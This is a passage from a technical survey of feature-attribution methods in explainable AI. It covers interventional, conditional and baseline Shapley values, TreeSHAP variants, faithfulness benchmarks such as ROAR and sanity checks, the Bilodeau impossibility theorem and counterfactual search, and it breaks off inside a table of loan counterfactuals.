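Suppose a lender's model uses income and savings, and an analyst wants its output for an applicant with €20,000 in savings when income is missing. The interventional version averages the model's outputs over the incomes of all applicants in the sample. The conditional version averages only over the incomes of applicants who also have €20,000 in savings. The single-baseline version uses the output for one chosen income. Some papers call interventional values "marginal" and conditional values "observational".

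### A two-feature example

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference using the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores its second feature. In the data, half of the cases are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1), so the two features are always equal. The case to explain is (1, 1), for which the model outputs 1.

The first step is to calculate v for every set of features. The table includes the two value functions that Janzing and colleagues compare, plus two single baselines.

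| Value function | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Baseline (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The interventional and conditional rows differ only in v({2}), where x₂ is 1 and x₁ is missing. The interventional version draws x₁ from all the data, where it is 0 half the time, so the average output is 0.5. The conditional version uses only the cases where x₂ is 1, and x₁ is also 1 in all of them, so the average output is 1.

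The second step is to put these numbers into the formula.

| Value function | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5 | ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0 |
| Conditional | ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25 | ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25 |
| Baseline (0, 0) | ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1 | ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0 |
| Baseline (1, 1) | ½(1 − 1) + ½(1 − 1) = 0 | ½(1 − 1) + ½(1 − 1) = 0 |

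All four rows satisfy Shapley's axioms. The conditional row gives x₂ a quarter of a point even though the model ignores x₂, but this doesn't break the dummy axiom, because x₂ is not a dummy in the conditional value function. Learning that x₂ is 1 reveals that x₁ is 1 too, which raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1.

The gap is smaller when the correlation is weaker. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) simulated the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ using normally distributed features with mean 0 and variance 1, and explained the input (1, 1, 1). When the features are independent, the interventional and conditional values are both 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of ρ, the interventional values stay the same, but the conditional values for x₂ and x₃ become 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. At a correlation of 0.5 they are 2.25 and 2.75, and both approach 2.5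 as the correlation approaches 1.

*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) proves when different ways of removing a feature give the same Shapley values. Conditional and interventional values are the same if the features are independent. Interventional and single-baseline values are the same if the model is linear and the baseline is the average case. But features in real data are rarely independent, and people mostly use SHAP on nonlinear models.

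### True to the model

Janzing and colleagues defend interventional values on causal grounds. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers entered into the model. A person's income may affect their savings, or something else may affect both, but in the model each input is a cause of the output, and anyone can change one input without changing the others. To measure an input's effect, an analyst should therefore set it to a value and let the remaining inputs vary as they usually do, which is how the interventional value function works. The conditional version mixes an input's effect with the effects of whatever tends to accompany it. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) also defends the interventional approach and calls the conditional one "fundamentally flawed" for correlated features.

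Sundararajan and Najmi found practical problems with conditional values as well. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. The model used only three of the ten available features: body mass index (BMI), blood pressure and one blood measurement. The other seven features also received nonzero conditional values, whereas their single-baseline values were zero. A nonzero conditional value could therefore mislead an auditor who wanted to confirm that a model ignores a protected feature.

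A feature's conditional score can fall when raising the feature raises the model's output. Another of their examples is the model 100x + y, with three equally common cases: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The conditional score for y is 16.1 at (1, 0) and −7.9 at (1, 1), although raising y from 0 to 1 raises the output from 100 to 101. This happens because y is 0 only when x is 1 in these data, so a low y is a sign of a high output.

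A further problem arises when patients have unique feature values. If nobody else in the data has exactly the same blood pressure as a patient, blood pressure alone identifies that patient. When this is true of every feature, any single feature is enough to determine the prediction, so all features receive equal scores. Sundararajan and Najmi report that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to produce this result. They also tried the usual remedy, which is to count similar patients as matches, and got different scores depending on whether "similar" meant within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations.

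Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of value on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They trained a logistic regression, which is linear in the log-odds of default, and ranked each applicant's features by each kind of value. They then replaced up to ten features with their averages, in the order of each ranking. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

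This outcome was close to guaranteed, because a feature's interventional value in a linear model is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the log-odds change when the feature moves to the average. The experiments by Janzing and colleagues, on simulated data and smartphone sensor readings, have the same weakness. Interventional values had smaller errors than conditional values, but the errors were measured against the weight times the distance from the average, which is the interventional value itself. Both studies show what interventional values are good for, but neither could have shown that conditional values are wrong.

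Sundararajan and Najmi favour a single baseline. They prove that it is the only method that satisfies a longer list of axioms, which apply to the model itself instead of the value function. A single baseline also lets an analyst fit the explanation to the reader. For a refused loan applicant, the baseline can have the same age as the applicant, so that age scores zero and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change. But somebody has to choose the baseline, and in the two-feature example that choice moves the score for x₁ from 1 to 0. Averaging over many baselines avoids this choice and gives the interventional value, which in the example is 0.5, the average of 1 and 0.

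### True to the data

The main objection to interventional values is that they depend on inputs that could not occur. In the two-feature example, v({2}) uses the model's output at (0, 1), although the two features are always equal. This is harmless when the model is f = x₁, but models learn only from real cases, so their output for impossible ones can be almost anything.

On the same data, the model 101x₁ − 100x₂ outputs 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), so it matches f = x₁ on every real case. Yet its interventional scores at (1, 1) are 50.5 and −50, compared with 0.5 and 0 for f = x₁. The conditional scores are 0.25 and 0.25 for both models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland raised this objection to interventional scores for risk management, where strongly correlated features can receive implausibly large scores. A defender of interventional scores could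 reply that the weights really are 101 and −100, and that anyone who entered (1, 0) would get an output of 101.

Conditional values also make more sense when the model is only a means of learning about the world. Chen and colleagues took gene activity measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the summed activity of 40 genes, picked at random from 1,000, plus noise. They then trained a Lasso model, a linear regression that sets most weights to zero, and ranked the genes by average score. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 true genes than the interventional ranking at every point in the list. When several genes rise and fall together, Lasso tends to pick one and drop the rest, and it may drop one that affects the response. Interventional values are zero for the dropped genes, while conditional values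 divide the credit among the group.

Credit for an unused feature can be informative too. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on US health survey records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. BMI, which they left out, had an interventional value of zero but a nonzero conditional value, because it is correlated with features the model uses. If the omitted feature were race or sex, a score above zero would be a sign that the model might be relying on a stand-in for it. Sundararajan and Najmi regard the same behaviour as a fault. The two views are compatible as long as the reader knows that the score measures how informative a feature is about the prediction, not whether the model uses it. Chen and colleagues note that a simple check of correlations could also find such stand-ins.

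They conclude that neither kind of value is right in general. A person who wants to know why a bank's model refused a loan needs an explanation that is true to the model, while a biologist looking for genes needs one that is true to the data. Their results somewhat weaken the case for conditional values, even in biology. Elastic Net, a relative of Lasso that spreads weight across correlated features, found about as many true genes with interventional values as Lasso did with conditional ones. Fitting Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the conditional values took six hours on a laptop. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) also lists the difficulty of estimating conditional expectations as a disadvantage, and describes the debate as ongoing.

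Other researchers have sought a compromise between the interventional and conditional versions, using knowledge of how the features affect each other in the world. The method in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) gives the same scores as the interventional version when two features only share a common cause, and the same scores as the conditional version when each affects the other. *cc-Shapley* (2026) conditions on the feature it is scoring but treats the other known features as if someone had set them by hand, which removes some misleading associations. Both methods need a causal diagram of the data, which a lender or hospital may not have.

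### What SHAP software computes

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values. To make the calculation practical, they assumed that features were independent and drew the missing values from a background sample. KernelSHAP therefore produces interventional values, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation is better than the definition, and wrote their paper partly to stop others from "improving" the approximation. Others had already done so in the R package shapr, which estimates conditional values. As a result, analysts using shapr and KernelSHAP can report "SHAP values" that mean different things.

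TreeSHAP, the version for tree models, has two variants. Interventional TreeSHAP uses a background sample, as KernelSHAP does. Path-dependent TreeSHAP needs none. When it reaches a split on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. Its designers meant this to approximate conditional values, but *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) points out that the weights implicitly treat the feature at each split as independent of the remaining features.

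*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) shows that the path-dependent variant computes neither conditional nor interventional values, and that its scores depend on how the tree is arranged. Suppose two trees output 1 when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and 0 otherwise. One tree checks x₁ first and the other checks x₂ first. The training data contain 48 cases of (0, 0), 48 of (1, 1), two of (1, 0) and two of (0, 1).

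For the input (1, 1) and the tree that starts with x₁, the path-dependent outputs are v(∅) = 0.48, v({1}) = 0.96, v({2}) = 0.5 and v({1, 2}) = 1. The score for x₁ is ½(0.96 − 0.48) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.49, and the score for x₂ is ½(0.5 − 0.48) + ½(1 − 0.96) = 0.03. The scores are swapped for the other tree, although both trees give the same output for every input. The interventional and conditional scores are both 0.26 for each feature with either tree. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) uses a similar pair of trees to prove that identical predictions can receive different path-dependent explanations.

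In the SHAP software, the feature_perturbation setting selects the variant. The default was interventional in 2023, but readers of a published chart of TreeSHAP scores cannot tell which variant produced it unless the authors say so.

### Missing features and interactions

The choice of value function explains only some disagreements between importance methods. Fumagalli and colleagues sort methods by masking, which is how they fill in missing features (with a baseline, interventionally or conditionally), and by how much of an interaction they credit to each feature involved. A pure effect is what a feature adds when all the others are missing, and a full effect is what it adds when all the others are present. A Shapley value lies in between because it divides each interaction equally among the features involved.

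*GRANITE*, by some of the same researchers, illustrates both sources of disagreement with the model 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄. The feature x₁ is normally distributed around 0, and x₂ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. When x₁ and x₂ are both 1, the pure effect of x₁ is 0, because 3x₁x₂ would be equally likely to be 3 or −3 if the value of x₂ were missing. The full effect is 3 and the Shapley value is 1.5. Because x₁ and x₂ are independent, the choice between conditional and interventional values does not cause these differences.

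The problem for x₄ is masking. It takes part in no interaction, but it is correlated with x₃, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability. When x₄ is 1, its pure interventional effect is 2, but its pure conditional effect is about 2.76 because a high x₄ suggests that x₃ is also high.

### Regions where explanations agree

Splitting the data into regions can reduce disagreement. In the same model, the term 3x₁x₂ becomes 3x₁ among cases in which x₂ is 1, so the pure, full and Shapley effects of x₁ are the same. *GRANITE* searches for such regions automatically. The user picks two kinds of explanation, and the algorithm measures the difference between them, summed over all features. It then tries up to 40 ways of splitting the data on each feature, keeps the split that reduces the disagreement most, and repeats this inside each new region. It stops at a set depth or when a region has too few cases,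 and undoes splits that bring little benefit.

The main test used hourly records of Capital Bikeshare bicycle rentals from 2011 and 2012, with ten features about time and weather. The researchers trained three models (gradient-boosted trees, a random forest and a neural network) and measured the remaining disagreement on data not used to find the regions. The table shows how much of the original disagreement was left, as a range across the three models.

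| Difference between the two explanations | Up to 2 regions | Up to 4 regions | Up to 8 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure or full effects on predictions | 26–30% | 10–12% | 3–4% |
| Pure or full effects on accuracy | 36–42% | 12–16% | 3–6% |
| Conditional or interventional effects on predictions | 36–37% | 15–18% | 11–16% |
| Conditional or interventional effects on accuracy | 21–26% | 6–10% | 2–5% |

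A single split removed well over half of the disagreement in every row. For predictions, separating working days from other days reduced the disagreement because rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, and an average over all days describes neither pattern.

Different ways of masking can give very different results for the same feature, such as the one that records whether a day is a working day. Permutation importance measures how much a model's error grows when an analyst shuffles one feature's values across all cases, and it ranked this feature second of the ten. Conditional importance shuffles values only among otherwise similar cases, and it gave the feature zero importance. The model relies on the feature, but the day of the week and whether it is a holiday determine its value. Once *GRANITE* had separated early hours, working days and other days,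 both methods gave the feature zero importance. The feature still matters, because the algorithm used it to draw the regions. Some of the improvement in the table may come from features like this one, which barely vary within a region and so leave little room for the methods' results to differ.

The researchers also tried Kin8nm, a simulation of a robot arm with eight joint angles. The algorithm needed eight regions, so a reader would have had to compare 64 curves. Allowing the explanation to include pairs of features cut the number of regions to four. They then tried the diabetes records that Sundararajan and Najmi used, with the ten features in three groups. Over all patients, BMI and blood pressure together mattered slightly more than the blood tests, but among patients with a low BMI, the blood tests mattered far more.

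*GRANITE* works best when a model's behaviour changes abruptly, for example between working days and weekends. If the behaviour changes gradually, agreement may require too many regions for anyone to read the result. The method's memory use also grows with the square of the number of cases, so the researchers found the regions using samples of 1,000 to 2,000 cases. An analyst can use the method to find where the choice between conditional and interventional values makes little difference, but it doesn't settle which are right.

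### Five choices behind a set of scores

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* extends this kind of sorting to methods that do not use Shapley values. The survey traces many disagreements to five choices, shown in the table, although no single method involves all of them.

| Choice | Question | Examples of methods |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be missing? | KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP |
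| Reference | What is the input compared with? | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT |
| Path | What route leads from the reference to the input? | Integrated Gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby? | LIME |
| Conservation rule | What quantity does the method pass back through the network? | Layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepLIFT |

The last row covers methods that divide a neural network's output among the units of each earlier layer, working backward until they reach the features. Layer-wise relevance propagation keeps the total the same at every layer. DeepLIFT instead divides the difference between the output and a reference output.

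The survey uses the model x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1) as an example. With a reference of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature a score of ½. With a reference of (1, 0), it gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1, because only x₂ differs between the reference and the input. The survey also includes a checklist for reporting such choices.

Two methods can use the same reference and still disagree because they take different paths from it. Integrated Gradients changes all the features together, whereas Shapley values switch them one at a time and average over every order, as Sundararajan and Najmi explain. Starting from (0, 0), the two methods give the same answer for x₁x₂ but can differ for min(x₁, x₂), the earlier example.

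## Tests and theorems that try to find the right feature importance method

Each method builds in its own choices, so many researchers have tried to settle the dispute by experiment. They score the explanations and keep the method that scores best. Most of these tests measure faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does with a particular input. Nobody knows the correct importance scores for a real black box, so every test uses a substitute for them, and the choice of substitute affects which method scores best.

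### Removing the top-ranked features

When the correct importance scores are unknown, the easiest substitute is the model's own output. In a deletion test, the experimenter ranks the features by their scores, replaces the top one with a neutral value, records the output, and repeats this down the list. The test rates an explanation higher if the output falls faster. An insertion test starts from a blank input and restores the top-ranked features first, so a good explanation makes the output rise quickly.

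Both tests need a replacement value. In the earlier model, 2 × income + savings, the applicant with an income of €10,000 and savings of €50,000 scores 7. The plain gradient ranks income first, while gradient times input ranks savings first.

| How the test removes a feature | Score without income | Score without savings | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets it to zero | 5 | 2 | Gradient times input |
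| Lowers it by €10,000 | 5 | 6 | Plain gradient |

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved a general version of this for linear models. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients get the best possible deletion score if the test sets features to zero, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad get it if the test adds random noise. Han and colleagues had seen the same difference in their life-expectancy experiment.

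Picard and colleagues then used the deletion test to compare more than 15 methods on an image classifier, with over 2,000 photographs. The ranking changed depending on whether the deleted pixels were replaced with noise, a single colour, a local average or shuffled pixels. The insertion test gave a steadier ranking, but for a poor reason. Methods earned 80% of their score while the pictures were still mostly blank and unlike anything in the training data, so the test favoured whichever method got the network past that stage soonest. None of the usual replacements both removed the information and left a normal-looking picture. For most of them, the network assigned a class with high confidence even when the replacement filled the whole image.

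### Retraining without the features

A network may do badly on images with greyed-out pixels simply because it wasn't trained on any. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The experimenter scores the pixels of every training and test image by importance, replaces the highest-scoring ones, up to a fixed share of each image, with the average colour, then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. A larger loss of accuracy indicates a better explanation.

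Hooker and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels at random from the ImageNet photographs, and the original network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A network retrained on the altered photographs reached 63.5%. Most of the drop in the ordinary deletion test therefore came from the pictures being unfamiliar to the network, not from lost information.

On three image datasets, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad did no better under ROAR than choosing pixels at random. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one averaging the squares of the noisy gradients and the other taking their variance, did far better than random.

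A weakness of ROAR is that it tests a retrained model instead of the one that needs explaining. If two features are always equal and the original model uses only one of them, the retrained model can use the other without losing accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest removing features in stages and watching for a sudden drop in accuracy when the last copy is removed.

A map's ROAR score also depends on the shape of the regions it highlights. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the importance maps before running ROAR. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons. This is probably because blurred maps cause whole patches to be removed. Song and colleagues tested the effect of shape by removing half of each bird photograph at random, without using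 the model. The retrained network was still 71% accurate when they removed scattered pixels, but only 28% accurate when they removed a rectangle of the same area.

### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested explanations without using replacement values. They explained a prediction, then replaced the network's learned weights with random ones layer by layer, starting from the output, and explained the prediction again after each step. An explanation that hardly changes cannot depend much on what the network learned. They also compared the explanations of a network trained on shuffled labels with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

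The plain gradient changed as it should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, did not, and its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on how the researchers measured similarity. When they ignored signs, the maps still resembled the originals after several layers had been randomised, but when they included signs, the rank correlation dropped to zero almost at once.

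These checks can rule out a method, but they can't show which of the methods that pass is best. For example, a method that returned the network's weights in scrambled order would pass. Whether a method fails may also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on specially built images containing several objects, and this time guided backpropagation passed.

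### Simulated data with known effects

Simulation comes closest to providing correct answers against which to check importance scores. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) generated data from formulas in which each feature adds its own separate effect, trained neural networks on the data, and compared the importance scores with the true effects. They had first repeated the comparison by Krishna and colleagues on COMPAS and found the same disagreement, which they suspected was mostly caused by different baselines.

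One of their formulas includes a feature X₂ that adds its own value to the output and has an average of 2. For a case with X₂ = 2, a method that compares with zero gives X₂ a score of about 2, while a method that compares with the average gives it about 0. X₂ may therefore rank first under one method and last under the other. Over many cases, though, the two methods' scores for X₂ differ only by a constant.

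Koenen and Wright therefore used correlation, which ignores constants, to compare a feature's scores with its true effects across 1,000 test cases. They used 12 features and repeated each simulation 200 times. Scores from Integrated Gradients with an average baseline and from methods based on Shapley values correlated strongly with the true effects, and so with each other. Gradient times input did well on linear effects but worse on curved ones. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad did little better than guessing.

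For linear effects, that last result was almost inevitable, since the gradient stays the same while the contribution varies from case to case. When the researchers instead tested whether the methods could identify which 10 of 20 features mattered at all, the plain gradient was almost perfect on linear effects, and Integrated Gradients showed clear weaknesses. Both simulations had known answers, yet the worst methods in one were among the best in the other.

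Koenen and Wright conclude that baselines are the main cause of disagreement. This is well supported for simple additive data but untested on data with correlated features or interactions, where the choice of value function and the way a method divides interactions among features matter most.

### Metrics that disagree with each other

If the tests ranked methods consistently, their individual flaws would matter less. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, checked this on tabular classification. The researchers, who work at the bank Capital One, used one synthetic and four public datasets, each with a logistic regression and a small neural network. They ran Deep SHAP, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients with four baselines each, added a set of random scores, and repeated everything three times. They then ranked the results with three metrics:

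- Prediction gap adds noise to the top k features and measures how far the output moves.
- Ablation alters features in order of importance and tracks how quickly the model's performance falls.
- Bottleneck distance compares the overall shape of a method's explanations with the shapes that other methods produce, and ranks the most typical method highest.

Barr and colleagues took the true scores for a logistic regression and shuffled a growing share of the rows, so each version was known to be worse than the one before. Only ablation put the versions in the correct order. Prediction gap was also sensitive to its settings. On a set of spam emails with 57 features, the best baseline for Integrated Gradients by this measure was a sample from the opposite class when k was 11 or less, a sample of training data when k was between 12 and 41, and the median of each feature when k was higher. With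 one type of noise, random scores beat one of the real explanations.

Barr and colleagues found little consensus among the metrics, but their list of winners suggests somewhat more agreement. For the neural networks, ablation and prediction gap gave the same top three explanations, in the same order, on all five datasets, though they differed lower down the rankings. This agreement is weaker evidence of consensus because both metrics work by disturbing the top-ranked features. Bottleneck distance gave different winners, but it measures resemblance to other methods and would favour a bad explanation if most of the candidates were bad. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), a large benchmark, found that rankings depend on how similar the metrics are to each other and to the methods they score.

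More recent work has also found that faithfulness metrics only partly agree. In *DocXEval* (2026), which tests explanations of models that read documents, one faithfulness metric correlated at about 0.5 to 0.65 with several others, while two metrics were unrelated to the rest. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) applied metrics to explanations known to be perfect. Two metrics gave average scores of 0.79 and 0.78, and a third indicated very low fidelity.

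In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) rewrote eight metrics in a common form and found that they test different claims. Some test whether the scores predict changes in the output, some whether the output depends on the top features, and some whether the top features are enough on their own. The researchers argue that much of the disagreement among metrics is therefore not measurement error.

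Two of these claims conflict. Suppose, for example, that a lender gives 0.6 points to anyone with a salary, a pension or both, and 0.4 points to anyone who owns a home. An applicant with all three scores 1. One explanation points to the salary and another to the home.

| Explanation | Score if only this feature is kept | Score if only this feature is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | 0.6 | 1 |
| Home | 0.4 | 0.6 |

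A metric that keeps only the named feature ranks salary first, while one that removes the named feature ranks home first, because the pension makes up for a missing salary. Both metrics describe the model correctly. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that whoever uses an explanation has to decide what it means before anyone can score it, and that a definite verdict is then possible.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

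No ranking of the popular methods holds across recent benchmarks. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) compared five methods on three simulated datasets with 20 features each, five or six of which mattered, and then ran ROAR on census records and credit card defaults. AGOP-IxG is Katakam's own method, which filters the gradient using typical gradients from the training data. The table shows the rank correlation with the true importance for the simulated data (higher is better) and the area under the accuracy curve for ROAR (lower is better).

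| Method | Linear | Nonlinear | Interactions | ROAR, census | ROAR, credit cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 | 0.4005 | 0.3787 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 | 0.3951 | 0.3743 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 | 0.3974 | 0.3755 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 | 0.3940 | 0.3813 |
| Gradient times input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 | 0.3942 | 0.3834 |

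LIME came second on the linear data and last on the other two simulations. AGOP-IxG led all three simulations but came last on the census records. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input took the top two places on the census records and the bottom two on the credit card data, although the ROAR differences are too small to matter much. The simulations score each method against the formula that generated the data, but the methods explain a network that learned this formula imperfectly, so a low score can result from the network's errors rather than the method's.

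*Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) reports faithfulness scores for LIME and SHAP on several datasets. They tied at 0.79 on one, LIME led 0.66 to 0.62 on another, and SHAP led 0.86 to 0.79 on a third. The margins of error overlapped each time. Random scores reached 0.56 to 0.65, so both methods were somewhat useful. In *VARSHAP* (2025), KernelSHAP's ranking depended on how it filled in missing values. It was among the best methods overall when it drew them from the data, but fell behind when it set them to zero. Each paper introduces its own method, which comes first on at least one measure.

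### The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, approached the problem mathematically. They asked whether a person who sees only a feature's importance score can work out how the model behaves when that feature changes a little. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

- Complete: the scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline, as in Shapley's efficiency axiom.
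- Linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes values of the feature outside the neighbourhood the person is asking about, and that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second assumption.

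Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any behaviour near the input and any number, there is a model that has exactly that behaviour and for which the feature gets exactly that score. So no rule based on the score can reliably tell two behaviours apart. For example, if a rule has to decide whether the output rises or falls with income, its worst-case chance of being right about a rising model plus its worst-case chance of being right about a falling one is at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

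Models with a single feature are enough to show why. Completeness then requires the feature's score to equal the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. In the table, the feature is income in units of €10,000, the applicant's income is 3, and the baseline is 0. Each model's output changes linearly between the points shown.

| Model | Output at 0 | At 2 | At 3 | At 4 | Importance score | Output if income rises 10% |
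|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 5.3 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 4.7 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 5.3 |
| D | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.7 |

Income has a score of zero in both models A and B, yet a raise helps the applicant in A and hurts in B. In models C and D income has a score of 3, and again a raise helps in one and hurts in the other. These scores are correct. A score of 3 means that the output is 3 higher at this income than at an income of zero, but it doesn't measure the effect of earning another €3,000.

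Bilodeau and colleagues give two pieces of evidence that the failures described by their worst-case theorem are not rare. First, they proved that for a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x with the coefficient a drawn at random, the score under certain baselines has the wrong sign 25% to 50% of the time when used to predict the effect of a small change in x. Second, they trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, sometimes did much better on tabular data but not on images.

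Later surveys describe the theorem loosely. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, so disagreement is unavoidable. But SHAP and Integrated Gradients each satisfy both completeness and linearity, and the theorem would hold even if every complete and linear method agreed. The summary better fits *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), which states that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear (strongly correlated).

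The theorem does not rule out several approaches. The gradient reliably shows the effect of a small enough change. Scores can also be informative if the user knows the model is simple, for example linear. Anyone who can query the model can try the change directly instead of using scores.

Bilodeau and colleagues worked out how many queries this takes. Suppose the output can change no faster than the feature does, and the user wants to know whether a change of up to 5% in the feature can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, n random queries detect such an effect with probability at least 1 − 0.6ⁿ, so five queries give at least a 92% chance. The number of queries needed rises steeply when features change together, and they estimate that ten features require about 20,000 queries for a 90% chance.

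### Whether a true importance exists

These results may mean that there is no true importance to find. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* takes roughly this view, and argues that asking which of two methods is correct is usually ill-posed, because it means asking which axioms one prefers. No ranking held up when the metric changed, which fits this view. So does the reversal in Koenen and Wright's simulations, where even complete knowledge of the data did not determine which method was best.

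Bilodeau and colleagues favour the other reading, that the word "importance" is too vague but precise questions have answers. For example, one query to the model shows whether its output rises when income rises by 10%. The evidence supports this reading too. Ablation recovered a ranking that Barr and colleagues had built in, and most of the methods in Koenen and Wright's first simulation agreed once the comparison accounted for their baselines.

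The two readings are compatible, since the first rules out only an importance that is left unspecified. But different precise questions can still give different rankings of the features. For the applicant with an income of €10,000 and savings of €50,000, a 10% rise in income adds 0.2 to the score and a 10% rise in savings adds 0.5, so savings matter more. An extra €10,000 of income adds 2 and an extra €10,000 of savings adds 1, so income matters more. Anyone with access to the model can confirm these numbers, but which comparison is relevant depends on the applicant's circumstances.

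## Ten counterfactual algorithms on forty datasets

Counterfactual explanations, like importance scores, can disagree, even when all of them are correct. Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual directly, but most decisions have many that pass this check, and different algorithms return different ones. In *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024) measured how much ten algorithms differ.

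### How an algorithm finds a counterfactual

Wachter and colleagues treat the search as a minimisation problem. For an input x and a target output y′, they look for the changed input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is large when the model's output for x′ is far from the target. The second is the distance between x′ and the original input. The number λ sets the weight of the first term, and the algorithm raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to the target.

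In the loan model, the score is 2 × income + savings, with income and savings measured in units of €10,000. The refused applicant has an income of 3 and savings of 2, and needs a score of 10. If d is the squared straight-line distance, λ = 1 gives an income of 3.67 and savings of 2.33, which score 9.67 and would still be refused. With λ = 10 the score is 9.96, and as λ grows the solution approaches (3.8, 2.4), which scores exactly 10.

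Wachter and colleagues tried three distance measures on their neural network for predicting law students' grades. The network predicted above-average results for one student with a grade-point average of 3.7 and an entrance exam score of 48, and they searched for the nearest hypothetical student with an average prediction. The plain squared distance gave an exam score of 45.9 and an impossible grade-point average of −1.6. Grade-point averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, so even a large change in them added little to the distance. When the researchers scaled each feature by its standard deviation, the grade-point average was 3.5 and the exam score was 33.1. When they added up the changes, each divided by the feature's median absolute deviation, the grade-point average stayed at 3.7 and the exam score fell to 32.4.

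### Four counterfactuals for one loan applicant

The loan applicant's counterfactual depends on the distance in the same way. The counterfactual in the last row of the table is a copy of the nearest approved applicant among the six in the earlier example.

| What the algorithm minimises | New income | New savings | Total change | Features changed | Distance to nearest approved applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
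| Total change | €40,000 | €20,000 | €10,000 | 1 | €10,000 |
| Straight-line distance | €38,000 | €24,000 | €12,000 | 2 | €8,000 |
| Total cost, if income costs three times as much as savings | €30,000 | €40,000 | €20,000 | 1 | €10,000 |
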